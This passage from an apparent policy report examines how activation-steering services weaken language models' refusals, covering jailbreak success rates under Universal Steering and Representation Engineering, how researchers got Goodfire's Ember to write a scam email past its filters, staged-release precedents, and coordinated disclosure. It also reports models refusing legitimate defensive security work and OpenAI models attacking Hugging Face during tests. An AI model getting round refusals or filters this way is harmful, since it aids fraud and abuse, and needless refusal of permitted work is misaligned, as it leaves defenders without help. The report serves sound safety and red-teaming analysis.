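Steering can also reduce a model's general capabilities and factual accuracy. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes steering Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini to refuse more reliably, which made it harder to jailbreak but lowered its scores on general benchmarks. In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, the interpretability company Goodfire steered the model to talk like a pirate and asked it about the Andromeda Galaxy. As the steering got stronger, the model began giving the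 galaxy's dimensions in nautical units, and eventually every factual claim was wrong. The language model that graded the answers still gave them high marks because it had been asked only about coherence and pirate style.

### Why a list of blocked features is not enough

The results on Llama suggest that there are too many dangerous features for a provider to find and remove from the ones it offers. Of the 1,000 features that Korznikov and colleagues tested, 817 produced a harmful answer to at least one of the 100 requests. The paper's text gives 353 as the number that did so for at least five requests, but a figure caption gives 668. The most damaging features had labels such as "brand identity" and "providing a list of options", so a reviewer would be unlikely to block them.

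The way providers label features explains part of the problem. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes showing Claude examples of text that activate a feature and asking what they have in common. The resulting label describes what the feature responds to, but a safety reviewer needs to know what the model will do when someone amplifies the feature. Goodfire suggested that labels based on a feature's effects might work better.

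Testing what each feature does is more promising, but the effects depend heavily on the request. Even the most damaging feature broke refusal on only 35 of the 100 requests, and a feature that broke refusal in one category was not much more likely to do so in another. A provider might test each feature on ten harmful requests and block it if any answer is harmful. A feature that breaks refusal on 4.6 percent of requests would pass this test with a probability of about 0.954¹⁰ = 0.62, assuming the requests are independent. Testing on all 100 requests would be stricter, but the provider would then have to remove 82 percent of the features, and the rest might still break refusal on requests outside the test.

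A provider also cannot prevent jailbreaks just by blocking features that resemble the refusal direction found in 2024, because Korznikov and colleagues found almost no similarity between the harmful features and a known refusal direction. Steering seems to disrupt how a model arrives at a refusal, which can happen even when the steering doesn't target that direction.

A list is even less useful on a service that lets users supply their own directions, because the provider has no labels to review. The same researchers built an attack that required only steering a model and reading its answers. It raised compliance with harmful requests on Falcon3 7B from 5.7 to 63.4 percent and reached 50.4 percent on Llama-3.1 70B, about twice the rate for random steering. It lowered the rate on Qwen2.5 32B.

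A provider therefore has to check the model's answers as well as the edits. An output filter can catch a harmful answer whichever feature caused it. The provider can also cap steering strength and watch for accounts that try one edit after another on the same harmful request. These measures don't require the provider to know in advance which features are dangerous, though none is reliable alone.

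### How far deliberate steering can go

Honest users weaken a model's refusals by accident. To test deliberate attempts, Agarwal, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad*, used two published methods, Universal Steering and Representation Engineering, to steer eight open-weight models towards compliance, and gave each steered model 100 harmful requests.

| Model | Harmful answers, Universal Steering | Harmful answers, Representation Engineering |
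|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 86% | 57% |
| Llama-3.3 70B (compressed) | 91% | 83% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2% | 59% |
| Qwen3 32B | 57% | 82% |
| Phi-4 3.8B | 1% | 67% |
| Phi-4 14B | 55% | 0% |

Neither method worked on the larger gpt-oss model. The researchers found no effective steering strength, because the model went from refusing most requests to producing gibberish as steering increased. This is encouraging, but two failed attacks are limited evidence of safety. Phi-4 14B would also have looked safe to a tester who tried only Representation Engineering, yet Universal Steering got harmful answers to more than half the requests. Nor does the result extend to the smaller gpt-oss model, which was the most vulnerable of the eight models under Universal Steering.

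These percentages are a better measure of compliance than of danger. Agarwal and colleagues used xAI's Grok-4 both to write the requests and to grade the answers, after GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to do the grading. Grok-4 graded one reply from the smallest Qwen model as compliant even though its advice on counterfeiting money amounted to using a fake bill, which would be useless to a criminal.

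All eight models in the audit are available for download, so it provides little evidence of how much risk a hosted service would add. People who want Llama-3.3 70B without its refusals can already find an abliterated copy. The results matter more to a company thinking of selling steering for a closed model. Its customers would gain a means of attack they didn't have before, and the model's good behaviour in ordinary chat would not indicate how well it could resist that attack.

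### What Goodfire did

Goodfire has published more about its safeguards than the other two providers considered here. In September 2024 it launched a preview that let people steer Llama-3 8B through a chat interface. It later opened Ember, a paid developer service that let customers steer Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B from their own programs. *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* lists three measures the company took before releasing Ember. It removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, monitored and filtered user inputs and model outputs, and let safety researchers apply for access to the removed features.

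Goodfire reported removing about 30 percent of the features for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.5 percent for the larger one. These figures include "dead" features, which almost never activate, so they don't show how many features the company considered harmful. Most of the features it removed for safety concerned graphic descriptions of crime.

These measures did not stop Korznikov and colleagues. Using the "brand identity" feature at the service's default settings, they got Llama-3.1 8B to write a scam email and, in a separate answer, violent instructions presented as fiction. Goodfire's filters either did not check these answers or failed to recognise them as harmful. The scam email opened with a disclaimer that the model would not write one, and such disclaimers may make harmful text harder for an automatic filter to spot. The researchers chose this feature because it had worked well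 in their earlier tests, so the result shows that the safeguards could fail but not how often they did.

It is less clear whether anyone outside the company tested Ember before launch. Goodfire worked with Haize Labs, a red-teaming firm, but the collaboration it describes used steering to find weaknesses in a model, which is different from attacking the steering service to test its filters. In the same post, Goodfire promised to work with red-teaming organisations on future releases. It later said it had done thorough red-teaming with outside researchers, but did not say who had tested Ember, what they tried or what they found.

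In January 2025, Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* offered the interpreter models (SAEs) behind Ember as free downloads, which let anyone with suitable hardware steer the same Llama models without Goodfire's filters. The announcement doesn't mention whether the downloads included the features removed from Ember. A few weeks earlier, Goodfire had argued that releasing SAEs for the leading open models would not meaningfully affect risks such as biological weapons, because the models were not capable enough. That argument about marginal risk was reasonable at the time, but it weakens as models become more capable. Goodfire acknowledged this by promising safety evaluations as it scaled up.

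Goodfire deprecated the preview and the developer service in February 2026 and now offers a hosted platform called Silico. According to Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*, companies that train or fine-tune models have to request access. Because access is gated and customers mostly bring their own models, outsiders can't just sign up to steer a public one.

Goodfire's *Silico Terms of Use* are less specific about misuse than the safeguards for Ember were. The use restrictions prohibit unlawful use but do not name any harmful subjects. Goodfire can suspend a customer whose use poses a security or legal risk to anyone. The terms also cover the recording of prompts, outputs and evaluation results, mainly to establish who may use that data for product development. These records could help Goodfire investigate misuse, but the terms don't require it to do so.

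### What NDIF and Neuronpedia do

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a free research service run by Northeastern University, with a computing centre at the University of Illinois. NDIF describes its users as researchers and students. Its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists models they can inspect and modify remotely, including Llama-3.1 405B and gpt-oss-20b, which gave the most harmful answers under Universal Steering in the *Breaking Bad* audit.

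Hosting gpt-oss-20b probably adds little risk, because many people could run a model of that size themselves. The 405-billion-parameter Llama is a harder case, because few people own the hardware for it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues urged people to monitor how the tools are used. They also published the software that runs the service, so another institution could set up its own version with stricter rules or none.

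NDIF appears to have made no public statement about whether it filters harmful requests, what it logs for safety purposes, or whether outsiders red-teamed the service before launch. Filtering would be awkward for such a service because many users want the model's internal values rather than text, and a filter that blocked every harmful answer would prevent researchers from studying why models give them. Checking who the users are would interfere less with their work.

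An open release can become a hosted service run by somebody else. In the autumn of 2025 Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features inside language models, added steering for Llama 3.3 70B, using the SAE that Goodfire had released. It advertised the update as arriving in time for researchers responding to conference reviewers. It limited batch requests to four prompts of modest length, apparently more to save computing power than to prevent misuse. As with NDIF, there appears to be no public account of content filters, safety logging or outside red-teaming for this service.

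| Service | Who may use it | What the provider filters | What it records | Outside red-team before launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ember (Goodfire), now deprecated | General access; removed features on application | Features, inputs and outputs | Says it monitors inputs and outputs | No results published |
| Silico (Goodfire) | Companies, on request | No subjects named in the use restrictions | Prompts, outputs and evaluation results | No statement apparent |
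| NDIF | Researchers and students | No statement apparent | No statement apparent | No statement apparent |
| Neuronpedia | Users of its website and programming interface | No statement apparent | No statement apparent | No statement apparent |

A provider may filter or log without advertising it, so the lack of a public statement doesn't prove that it has no safeguards. But outsiders can't assess safeguards they don't know about. Even Abliteration.ai, whose selling point is a model that doesn't refuse, has told journalists which subjects it blocks.

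### Hosted access for auditors

Closing these services to everyone would have drawbacks for safety. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that an auditor who can only send prompts and read answers will miss too much. With white-box access, the auditor can mount stronger attacks, study how the model reaches its answers, and fine-tune it to find out what else it can do. The paper also discusses technical, physical and legal safeguards that could give auditors this access with little risk of the model leaking.

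Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager examined what access researchers need in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023). Structured access is roughly what hosted access means here, applied to a developer's model. They found that insufficient access often holds research back, but that different fields need very different kinds. Someone studying political bias may need only the model's answers, while an interpretability researcher needs its activations. A provider can therefore give each group only the access its work requires.

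The *Breaking Bad* results support the auditors' case. A tester who could only chat with Llama-3.3 70B would see it usually refuse harmful requests, but could not learn that steering could reverse its refusals on nine requests out of ten. That knowledge would help a company with a closed model decide how carefully to guard the parameters, or whether to sell steering at all.

An auditor who depends on a host is less independent, because the host decides who gets access, can watch the tests as they happen, and can withdraw access from an auditor whose findings it dislikes. Commercial terms can also limit an auditor. The standard Silico contract allows customers to use the platform only for internal business purposes. It also gives Goodfire a permanent licence to use their prompts and evaluation results to improve the platform, as long as this doesn't identify them or reveal confidential information.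 These terms are ordinary for a company debugging its own model, but an auditor who wants to publish, or to keep its test methods from the host, would need to negotiate different ones.

Hosting also makes replication harder. Korznikov and colleagues attacked Ember using default settings that Goodfire had kept proprietary, and Goodfire has since deprecated the service, so other researchers may be unable to repeat that test exactly. They can still repeat the experiments with 1,000 features, because the SAE and the Llama model are free to download. NDIF aims to support reproducible experiments, and its open software and open-weight models make that realistic. A hosted audit of a closed model would be harder to repeat unless the developer agreed to preserve the exact version that the auditors tested.

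Researchers used hosted access in 2025 and 2026. Korznikov's test of Ember was in effect an outside audit of the service, conducted through the service itself. Neuronpedia's update served researchers working to a conference deadline. But both examples involve open-weight models, which a well-equipped team could have run without a host, so they don't show how structured access would work for a closed model, where an auditor has no alternative and the developer has more to lose from a leak.

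### Designing a red-team before release

A provider that wants to know whether its steering service is safe to open can estimate the service's marginal risk by testing with and without it:

added success = success rate with the tool − success rate without it

"Success" here means that the tester obtains a harmful answer that would actually be useful. The right comparison depends on whose behaviour concerns the provider. For honest customers, testers should apply ordinary features for ordinary purposes and compare the results with those from the unsteered model. For misusers, they should compare the service with the best alternative such people already have, which for many open-weight models is an abliterated copy. A service for Llama-3.1 8B could easily fail the first comparison, because steering makes harmful answers more likely, and pass the second, because it offers misusers nothing beyond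 what an abliterated copy does. It would then need protection against accidents more than against determined criminals.

Testers should run both comparisons with the service's filters on, to see what a customer could obtain, and then with them off, to see how much depends on the filters. They should also use several methods of attack, because testers using only one might have declared Phi-4 14B safe. People need to check a sample of the grading for accuracy and usefulness, because an automatic grader tends to detect only what its instructions cover, as in the pirate experiment.

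The testers should be independent of the provider, choose their own methods and receive the same fee whatever they find. They need access to the features the provider has blocked, since users may find a way around the block. The contract should let them publish the overall result, even if the service fails, while keeping any working attacks private.

Before testing starts, the provider should write down how much added success it will accept. Otherwise, a company with a launch date will be tempted to accept whatever the testers find. Suppose the limit is 2 percentage points. Testers find 10 harmful answers among 1,000 from the unsteered model and 50 among 1,000 from the steered model. The added success is 5 − 1 = 4 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2.5 to 5.5. The whole interval is above the limit, so the service fails.

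With only 100 answers from each, one harmful answer in the first set and five in the second would still give an estimate of 4 points, but the interval would run from about −0.7 to 8.7, so the provider could not tell whether the service had passed. The provider should decide beforehand to test further, rather than launch, if the result is unclear. The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent, so the testers need many different requests and features. Asking the same few questions hundreds of times would make the result look more certain than it is.

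A provider should set a separate limit for each kind of harm, because an average can hide large differences. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests with random steering, Llama complied with 13 percent of requests about fraud but only 0.1 percent of those about economic harm. A provider might tolerate a small increase in compliance with requests for spam, but none with requests for detailed help with weapons. Testing can never show that the increase is exactly zero, so for the most serious categories the provider should require that testers find no useful answer in a large and varied set of attempts.

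A pass on the test applies only to the version of the service that was tested. The provider should repeat the test when it changes the model, adds features, allows stronger steering or alters a filter. The two gpt-oss models show why a new model needs its own test, even when it comes from the same family. Smaller changes might need only a shorter test of what changed. The provider could also open the service in stages and watch for attacks that the testers missed.

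A research service like NDIF would almost inevitably fail the comparison with an unsteered model, because it exists to let people change a model's internals freely. The relevant comparison is with existing alternatives, and the result will differ between the models the service hosts. For a small model that anyone can run at home, the service may add almost nothing to misusers' success. For a 405-billion-parameter model, the testers would have to estimate how many misusers could get the computing power elsewhere. If few could, the service could keep the small models open to all its users and ask for a research plan from those who want to edit the largest.

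## Two precedents for controlled release: GPT-2 and a biosecurity study

In 2019 OpenAI controlled the release of its language model GPT-2 mainly through timing, publishing it in four steps over nine months. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft published a biosecurity study but restricted its riskier data and code to applicants whom an outside organisation had vetted. The makers of an activation-editing tool can stagger its release, restrict who gets it, or do both, although neither precedent involved such a tool.

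### Four sizes of GPT-2 in nine months

GPT-2 continues whatever text a user gives it. It is small and weak by current standards, but it could write coherent paragraphs. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists the misuses OpenAI feared, including fake news articles, impersonation in email and automated abuse on social media. Most of the report's lead writers worked at OpenAI, so this is largely the company's own account.

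Because larger models generally write better, OpenAI released the smallest version first and used what it learned to decide about the next.

| Stage in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI released with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions, part of the training data, a basic detector |
| August | 774 million | A report and a template for sharing models with partners |
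| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector and an updated report |

OpenAI hoped the delay would give researchers time to find ways to limit misuse, and the public time to become more sceptical of what it read.

OpenAI also limited who could use versions of GPT-2 that were not yet public, sharing them with four outside partners for study. Under its standard agreement, a partner could not pass the model on or use it commercially. The partner had to report on its work every four weeks and send OpenAI any paper for a safety review 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

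Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the next size up 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI gave the small gain between the last two as one reason to release the largest version. A centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied use by extremists and showed that further training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. The University of Oregon tested the model for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how easily software could detect its text.

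In August OpenAI estimated that a system for detecting generated text would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate to work, but the detector it released in November caught only about 95 percent of the largest model's text.

OpenAI also watched public forums, including some with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people discussing misuse, most of whom seemed to understand little about machine learning, but no clear cases of people sharing malicious code and no large-scale misuse. In November the company reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Solaiman and colleagues add that governments and sophisticated criminal groups are hard to observe, and that several governments had already experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

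### Whether the delay prevented anything

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had published a model as large as its biggest version. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had planned to publish his replication but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Later that month, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that others could. The delay depended on every capable group cooperating, and this small team ended it at least two months before OpenAI did. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, saying it wanted to give other developers a complete test case.

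*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was controversial from the start. Some critics thought the warnings were meant to get publicity, and by the final stage the warnings had become something of a joke, judging by the headline of The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). Outsiders can't determine OpenAI's motives, but the warnings may have been partly counterproductive, since Solaiman and colleagues attribute forum discussions of misuse to the media attention that followed the first announcement.

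Other critics said the delay achieved little. OpenAI acknowledged that skilled groups could train their own model. In its report, OpenAI said it expected the staged release to affect mainly malicious users with low or moderate skill and resources, but the ones it observed did not seem able to do much with a model anyway. The delay could have stopped only people who could use a finished model but could not make or find another one, and there may have been few of them.

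The absence of observed misuse does not show whether the staging worked, because it would be about as likely if the staging had been unnecessary. Suppose someone initially considers the two explanations equally likely, and thinks the chance of seeing no misuse is 90 percent if the staging worked and 95 percent if it was unnecessary. Seeing none should lower their probability that the staging worked from 50 percent to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.95), or about 49 percent.

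The last few months are more informative because the Brown model was already public and OpenAI still saw no misuse. If the delay had been the only thing stopping misusers, some should have appeared by then. This suggests the final stage of the delay was unnecessary, at least for the kind of misuser OpenAI could observe. The evidence is modest because the period was short and many would-be misusers may never have heard of the Brown model.

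The stages produced useful research, though it is unclear what result would have stopped the release. In August OpenAI said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change its plans, but it set no threshold for either. It then released the largest version despite Middlebury's finding about propaganda. Outside researchers waited only nine months for that version, which OpenAI could have withheld permanently, and Zhang and Nanda later ran some of their patching experiments on it.

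### A private repair, then access by application

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues found that this software did not reliably detect some sequences designed with AI, and they helped fix it (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, 2025).

The project began in late 2023, while the team was preparing for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. According to The Tech (2025), Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, brought the paper to the workshop and told the team they probably did not want to distribute it.

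The team followed a practice from computer security, where researchers keep a newly found flaw secret until the software's maker has a fix. Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, describes in *When AI Meets Biology* ten months of confidential work with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to develop and distribute patches. The team waited to publish until the patches were in wide use. The paper appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025, about two years after the project began.

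Even then, the team thought its detailed methods could help an attacker. It consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full publication so that other researchers could reproduce and extend the work, while others urged restraint. The team decided to publish the paper and sort the data and code into tiers by potential hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software.

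The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, decides who gets the restricted material. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts then considers whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research. Successful applicants sign an agreement tailored to their use, in which they promise not to disclose what they receive.

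IBBIS can also move material out of the restricted tiers once the risk has subsided, although Microsoft gives no test for deciding when that has happened. If IBBIS can no longer do the job, another trusted organisation is to take over. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the programme permanently, so IBBIS does not have to ask the company for money every year.

IBBIS is connected to the study through Tessa Alexanian, the paper's second author, who worked there. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* also lists contributors from companies that sell DNA. Their involvement probably made the repair faster, and a gatekeeper needs to understand the material. But an applicant who wanted to challenge the study's findings might prefer a committee with no connection to it.

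The evidence that the patches worked is much better than the evidence that the access restrictions did. The team tested the screening software before and after the patches and found a large improvement. Nobody can measure the restrictions' effect in the same way. As with GPT-2, an absence of misuse would not prove that they were needed. Microsoft's account also gives no figures for how many people applied for access or how many IBBIS turned down, so it is too early to say how much the restrictions hinder research.

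### What carries over to an activation-editing tool

Horvitz proposes the arrangement as a template for sensitive research in other fields. Software that removes a model's refusals differs from both precedents in ways that make control harder.

| | GPT-2 | Biosecurity study | Tool that removes refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone needs to rebuild it | Training data, computing power and skill | Expertise in biology and software | A published method and a capable programmer |
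| Who can repair the weakness | Nobody directly, though readers and websites can adapt | DNA companies, by updating their software | Developers, but only for models they host or have not yet released |
| Who decides on access | OpenAI | IBBIS | The makers, unless they find a gatekeeper |

GPT-2 came in four versions that differed in ability, but an editing tool has no smaller version to release first. The method that Arditi's team published worked on models of very different sizes, so code tested on a small model may need little change to work on a large one. The tool's makers could instead release its functions in stages, for example by letting users read activations before letting them change any. That would delay beginners, but a programmer could add the missing function.

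Tools given only to approved users can also leak. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service before releasing the weights, which leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. A script that removes refusals is far smaller than an image generator, so an approved user could pass it on in a message.

The most important difference is that the vulnerability in the biosecurity case could be patched. Secrecy protected everyone until the DNA companies had installed the patches, which continued to provide protection after publication. Open-weight models that people have already downloaded get no such patch, so they would be just as vulnerable after a period of secrecy as before it.

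The biosecurity approach would suit a tool that defeats a new defence a developer is about to build into an open-weight model. The toolmakers could warn the developer privately, wait while it changes the training, and publish once the stronger model is released.

Time might also help with a danger that Solaiman and colleagues foresaw in 2019. They expected an easy interface to eventually let unskilled people misuse language models, and said it was difficult to predict when. For refusal removal, that interface was Heretic. Makers of a less convenient tool could publish it for researchers and hold back a one-command version, although this helps only until somebody else writes one.

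In 2019, OpenAI had to look for misuse of GPT-2 in forum posts. Makers of editing tools are better placed, because people who remove a model's refusals often upload the result to Hugging Face. After a first stage of release, the makers could count the uploaded models that had been altered with their tool, as 10a Labs did for Heretic. The count would measure the supply of altered models rather than harm, but the makers could still set a threshold on it. Gated access to an editing tool could also have a clearer end date than the biosecurity study's, because the makers can drop the restriction once someone else publishes an equivalent tool.

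### Who could act as the gatekeeper

*Science* and Microsoft could turn to an existing biosecurity organisation. It is unclear whether interpretability researchers have a comparable one. A small team could vet applicants itself, but it would have little experience of judging strangers, and people might suspect it of favouring friends or refusing critics.

To solve that problem, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" that would decide who gets early access to a new model. A board would also make auditors less dependent on the developer's goodwill. OpenAI's partners lacked this protection in 2019, because OpenAI had chosen them and had to approve their papers. A similar board could decide who gets access to editing tools, and it could be small if the tools' makers restricted only the material specific to removing refusals.

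Biology is further ahead than interpretability on controlled release. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out how developers can set access to a tool according to its risk. Interpretability researchers could adapt it, but they would still need an organisation with the staff to apply it.

The National Deep Inference Fabric is one plausible candidate. It already gives researchers and students hosted access to models, and its staff understand editing tools. It would need a committee to review applications and lasting funding. It also develops and openly publishes its own editing library, so it might have trouble appearing neutral when deciding whether someone else's library should stay restricted.

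Any gatekeeper that asks applicants where they work, as IBBIS does, would have to take care not to exclude independent researchers such as Arditi. It could ask them for a research plan and a reference instead.

### OpenAI's release of Astra in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI again combined control by time and control by person, this time for a far more capable model. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to make Astra widely available soon, but at first to let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

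Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that the testers are people and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, including the US government. OpenAI declined to name the others. It planned to widen access later through Daybreak, a two-tier programme. OpenAI says that Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders its general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and that Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for cybersecurity.

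Everyone else gets a more cautious model. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI expected this caution to interfere with some legitimate work. Hugging Face had run into the same problem in July, after OpenAI models undergoing tests attacked it. Forlini reports that Hugging Face asked Anthropic's models for help, but they refused, so it used an open-source Chinese model.

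The vetting for the lower tier seems light. Max Justicz, a startup founder who looks for security flaws as a hobby, told Fernholz (*OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*) that he had joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driving licence. He then used an earlier model to find a severe flaw affecting Ubuntu, a widely used operating system, and reported it to the software's maintainers, who fixed it. Stricter vetting might have kept him out, but a criminal could also upload a driving licence, so OpenAI must rely heavily on watching what people do after they join.

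On 5 November OpenAI began the next stage by releasing GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research. Selected Daybreak Red customers got access first, and all approved customers in that tier were to follow within weeks, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. By default, customers' programs can reach the model only from approved networks. Around the start of December, OpenAI extended access through Daybreak Red to eligible customers of Amazon's cloud service.

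OpenAI can reverse these steps because the model stays on servers the company controls. It could not do this with GPT-2 after releasing the weights.

Defenders can also use their head start to find and fix flaws. OpenAI says that its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 588 previously unknown flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and 81 serious ones in the Firefox browser. Outsiders have verified little of this work. If the figures are right, the delay resembles the private repair period in the biosecurity case, because attackers who get a similar model later can't use flaws that maintainers have already fixed.

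The head start may be short. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian-language news report, describes tests by the company Vals on simulated corporate networks. OpenAI's restricted cyber model completed 81 percent of the tasks, and an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek completed 73 percent. Simulated networks may be easier than real ones, but anyone can download the DeepSeek model. Fernholz also reports that defenders already have more flaws than they can fix.

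## What authors of attack research tell developers, publish and withhold

Like the biosecurity team, some researchers who attack language models tell the affected developer about a flaw and allow time for a fix before they publish. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure. It achieves much less when people have already downloaded the flawed model, and the researchers' main decision is then how much of the attack to make public.

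### Two attacks on commercial models

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented an automated way to produce adversarial suffixes, strings of text that make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. Before publishing, the researchers told the companies whose closed models they had attacked, and they expected the examples in the paper to stop working as a result. They wrote that it was unclear how anyone could adequately address the underlying weakness, "if at all", but they still published the full method and code.

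They argued for publishing because the technique was simple, similar ones had appeared before, and any dedicated team would eventually have found it. They also said the added harm was small for the time being, since people were already sharing handwritten jailbreaks widely, but they expected the risk to grow as models began to act on their own. Their advance notice let companies block particular strings, but anyone with the code could search for new ones. Arditi's team made much the same case for publishing a year later.

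Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) found in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that outsiders could extract part of a commercial model. They reported the flaw to OpenAI and released the paper only after the company had responded and reduced the risk. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) cite this as a good example of coordinated disclosure in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*.

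The two papers were probably handled differently because of the flaws they described rather than the researchers' principles, since Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr worked on both. OpenAI could change its service for every customer at once, whereas nobody knew how to make a model resist adversarial suffixes in general. Waiting longer in 2023 would have helped only if somebody had found a defence in the meantime.

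### What a notice period can achieve

In ordinary software, disclosure is a race between the people installing a fix and the people exploiting the flaw. Lent and colleagues cite a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7, according to which attackers used more than half of the widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. A head start for the software's maker can therefore matter a great deal. Lent and colleagues recommend telling the maker 60 to 90 days before publication. Roughly:

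exposed time after publication = time until everyone has the fix − length of notice

Publishing an attack leaves users exposed if the fix takes longer than the notice period. Suppose a company gets 90 days' notice. If it needs 30 days to change its service, the fix is in place well before the paper appears. If it needs 150 days to retrain its model, its customers are exposed for 60 days. If the flaw is in a model that people have copied to their own computers and never update, the exposure never ends, and a longer notice period only delays its start.

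The need to retrain is a common obstacle to fixing a model, even for companies that control it. Lent and colleagues point out that changing a few lines of code will rarely fix a model, because the weakness may be spread through everything it learned. Their example is LAION-5B, a huge public collection of images in which researchers found child sexual abuse material. Its maintainers took it offline, but this did not change the models already trained on it. Each developer had to decide whether to retrain or accept the risk. The researchers' warning was still useful, because developers could not have made that decision without it.

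Refusal removal also poses a difficulty for coordinated disclosure, which assumes that the person running the vulnerable software is the potential victim and wants it fixed. A hospital with a flaw in its records system, for example, will install the patch. But someone who wants an open-weight model to help with fraud is both its user and its attacker, and would keep the old version even if the developer published a hardened one the next day.

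Other attacks on open-weight models do have victims who would welcome a repair. For example, somebody can plant a backdoor in a model, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. A company that unknowingly built a product on such a model would gladly replace it. Telling the developer, or the website that distributes the model, can protect that company.

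Lent and colleagues take a comparable dilemma from earlier work on security ethics. Researchers find a flaw in a medical device implanted in many patients, but the manufacturer has gone out of business. Publishing would respect the patients' right to know about the danger, but would also worry them about something they may be unable to fix. According to the earlier work, moral philosophy could support either choice. Researchers who find a flaw in downloaded weights are in a similar position, except that some of the people they would inform can act on the news: companies choosing a model, developers training the next one, and officials deciding what to require of them.

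For open-weight models, Lent and colleagues recommend making a best effort to alert the developer and, if that fails, posting a public notice on the model's download page. Attackers can also read a public notice, so a private message makes more sense for a flaw that the developer can still keep out of its next release.

Disclosure also requires researchers to write to developers individually, which is harder to scale up than the experiments. Lent and colleagues note that their field encourages researchers to test more and more models. Arditi's team tested models from four developers, and the TamperBench team attacked 21 open-weight models. A researcher who finds that one method works on nearly every model has many people to contact, few of whom can fix models that have already been released.

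### Eighty papers on attacks and defences

Lent and colleagues read 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology, 60 from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024. They found the papers by searching the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body, for terms associated with common attacks. They recorded whether each paper discussed ethics or misuse, whether it mentioned telling a developer, and whether its code was available.

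None of the 80 papers reported coordinated disclosure, and 41 did not discuss ethics. Misuse was the harm papers mentioned most often, but only 37 percent mentioned it. Some researchers who proposed defences wrote that their work carried no risk or could not be misused. Others disagreed, and one team warned that attackers could study its defence to get around it.

The count of zero may exaggerate how often researchers failed to warn developers. Lent and colleagues could count only what researchers wrote down, and some may have emailed a developer without mentioning it. Many of the papers attacked models that the researchers had trained themselves, which left nobody to tell, or old models such as Google's BERT. The sample also includes papers that only propose defences. It excludes preprints, among which Lent and colleagues name the adversarial-suffix paper, so the survey could not have counted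 the notice its authors gave. The finding matters most for the papers that attacked newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, because those models had an owner who could respond. These papers do not report whether anyone had told the owner.

Lent and colleagues also criticise the field for sharing too little. They class 36 percent of the papers as functionally closed-source, apparently including some with broken links or links to empty pages. They argue that attackers will always find time to rebuild an attack from a paper, while defenders are busy and need working code to test their systems.

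That argument is right about skilled and motivated attackers. It fits the history of abliteration less well, because the surge in altered models came only with Heretic, long after working code was public. Many people who would use an attack evidently won't put in much work to get it. The J.P. Morgan team's tests also suggested that defenders don't always need working code.

### Fifty-four papers on AI hacking agents

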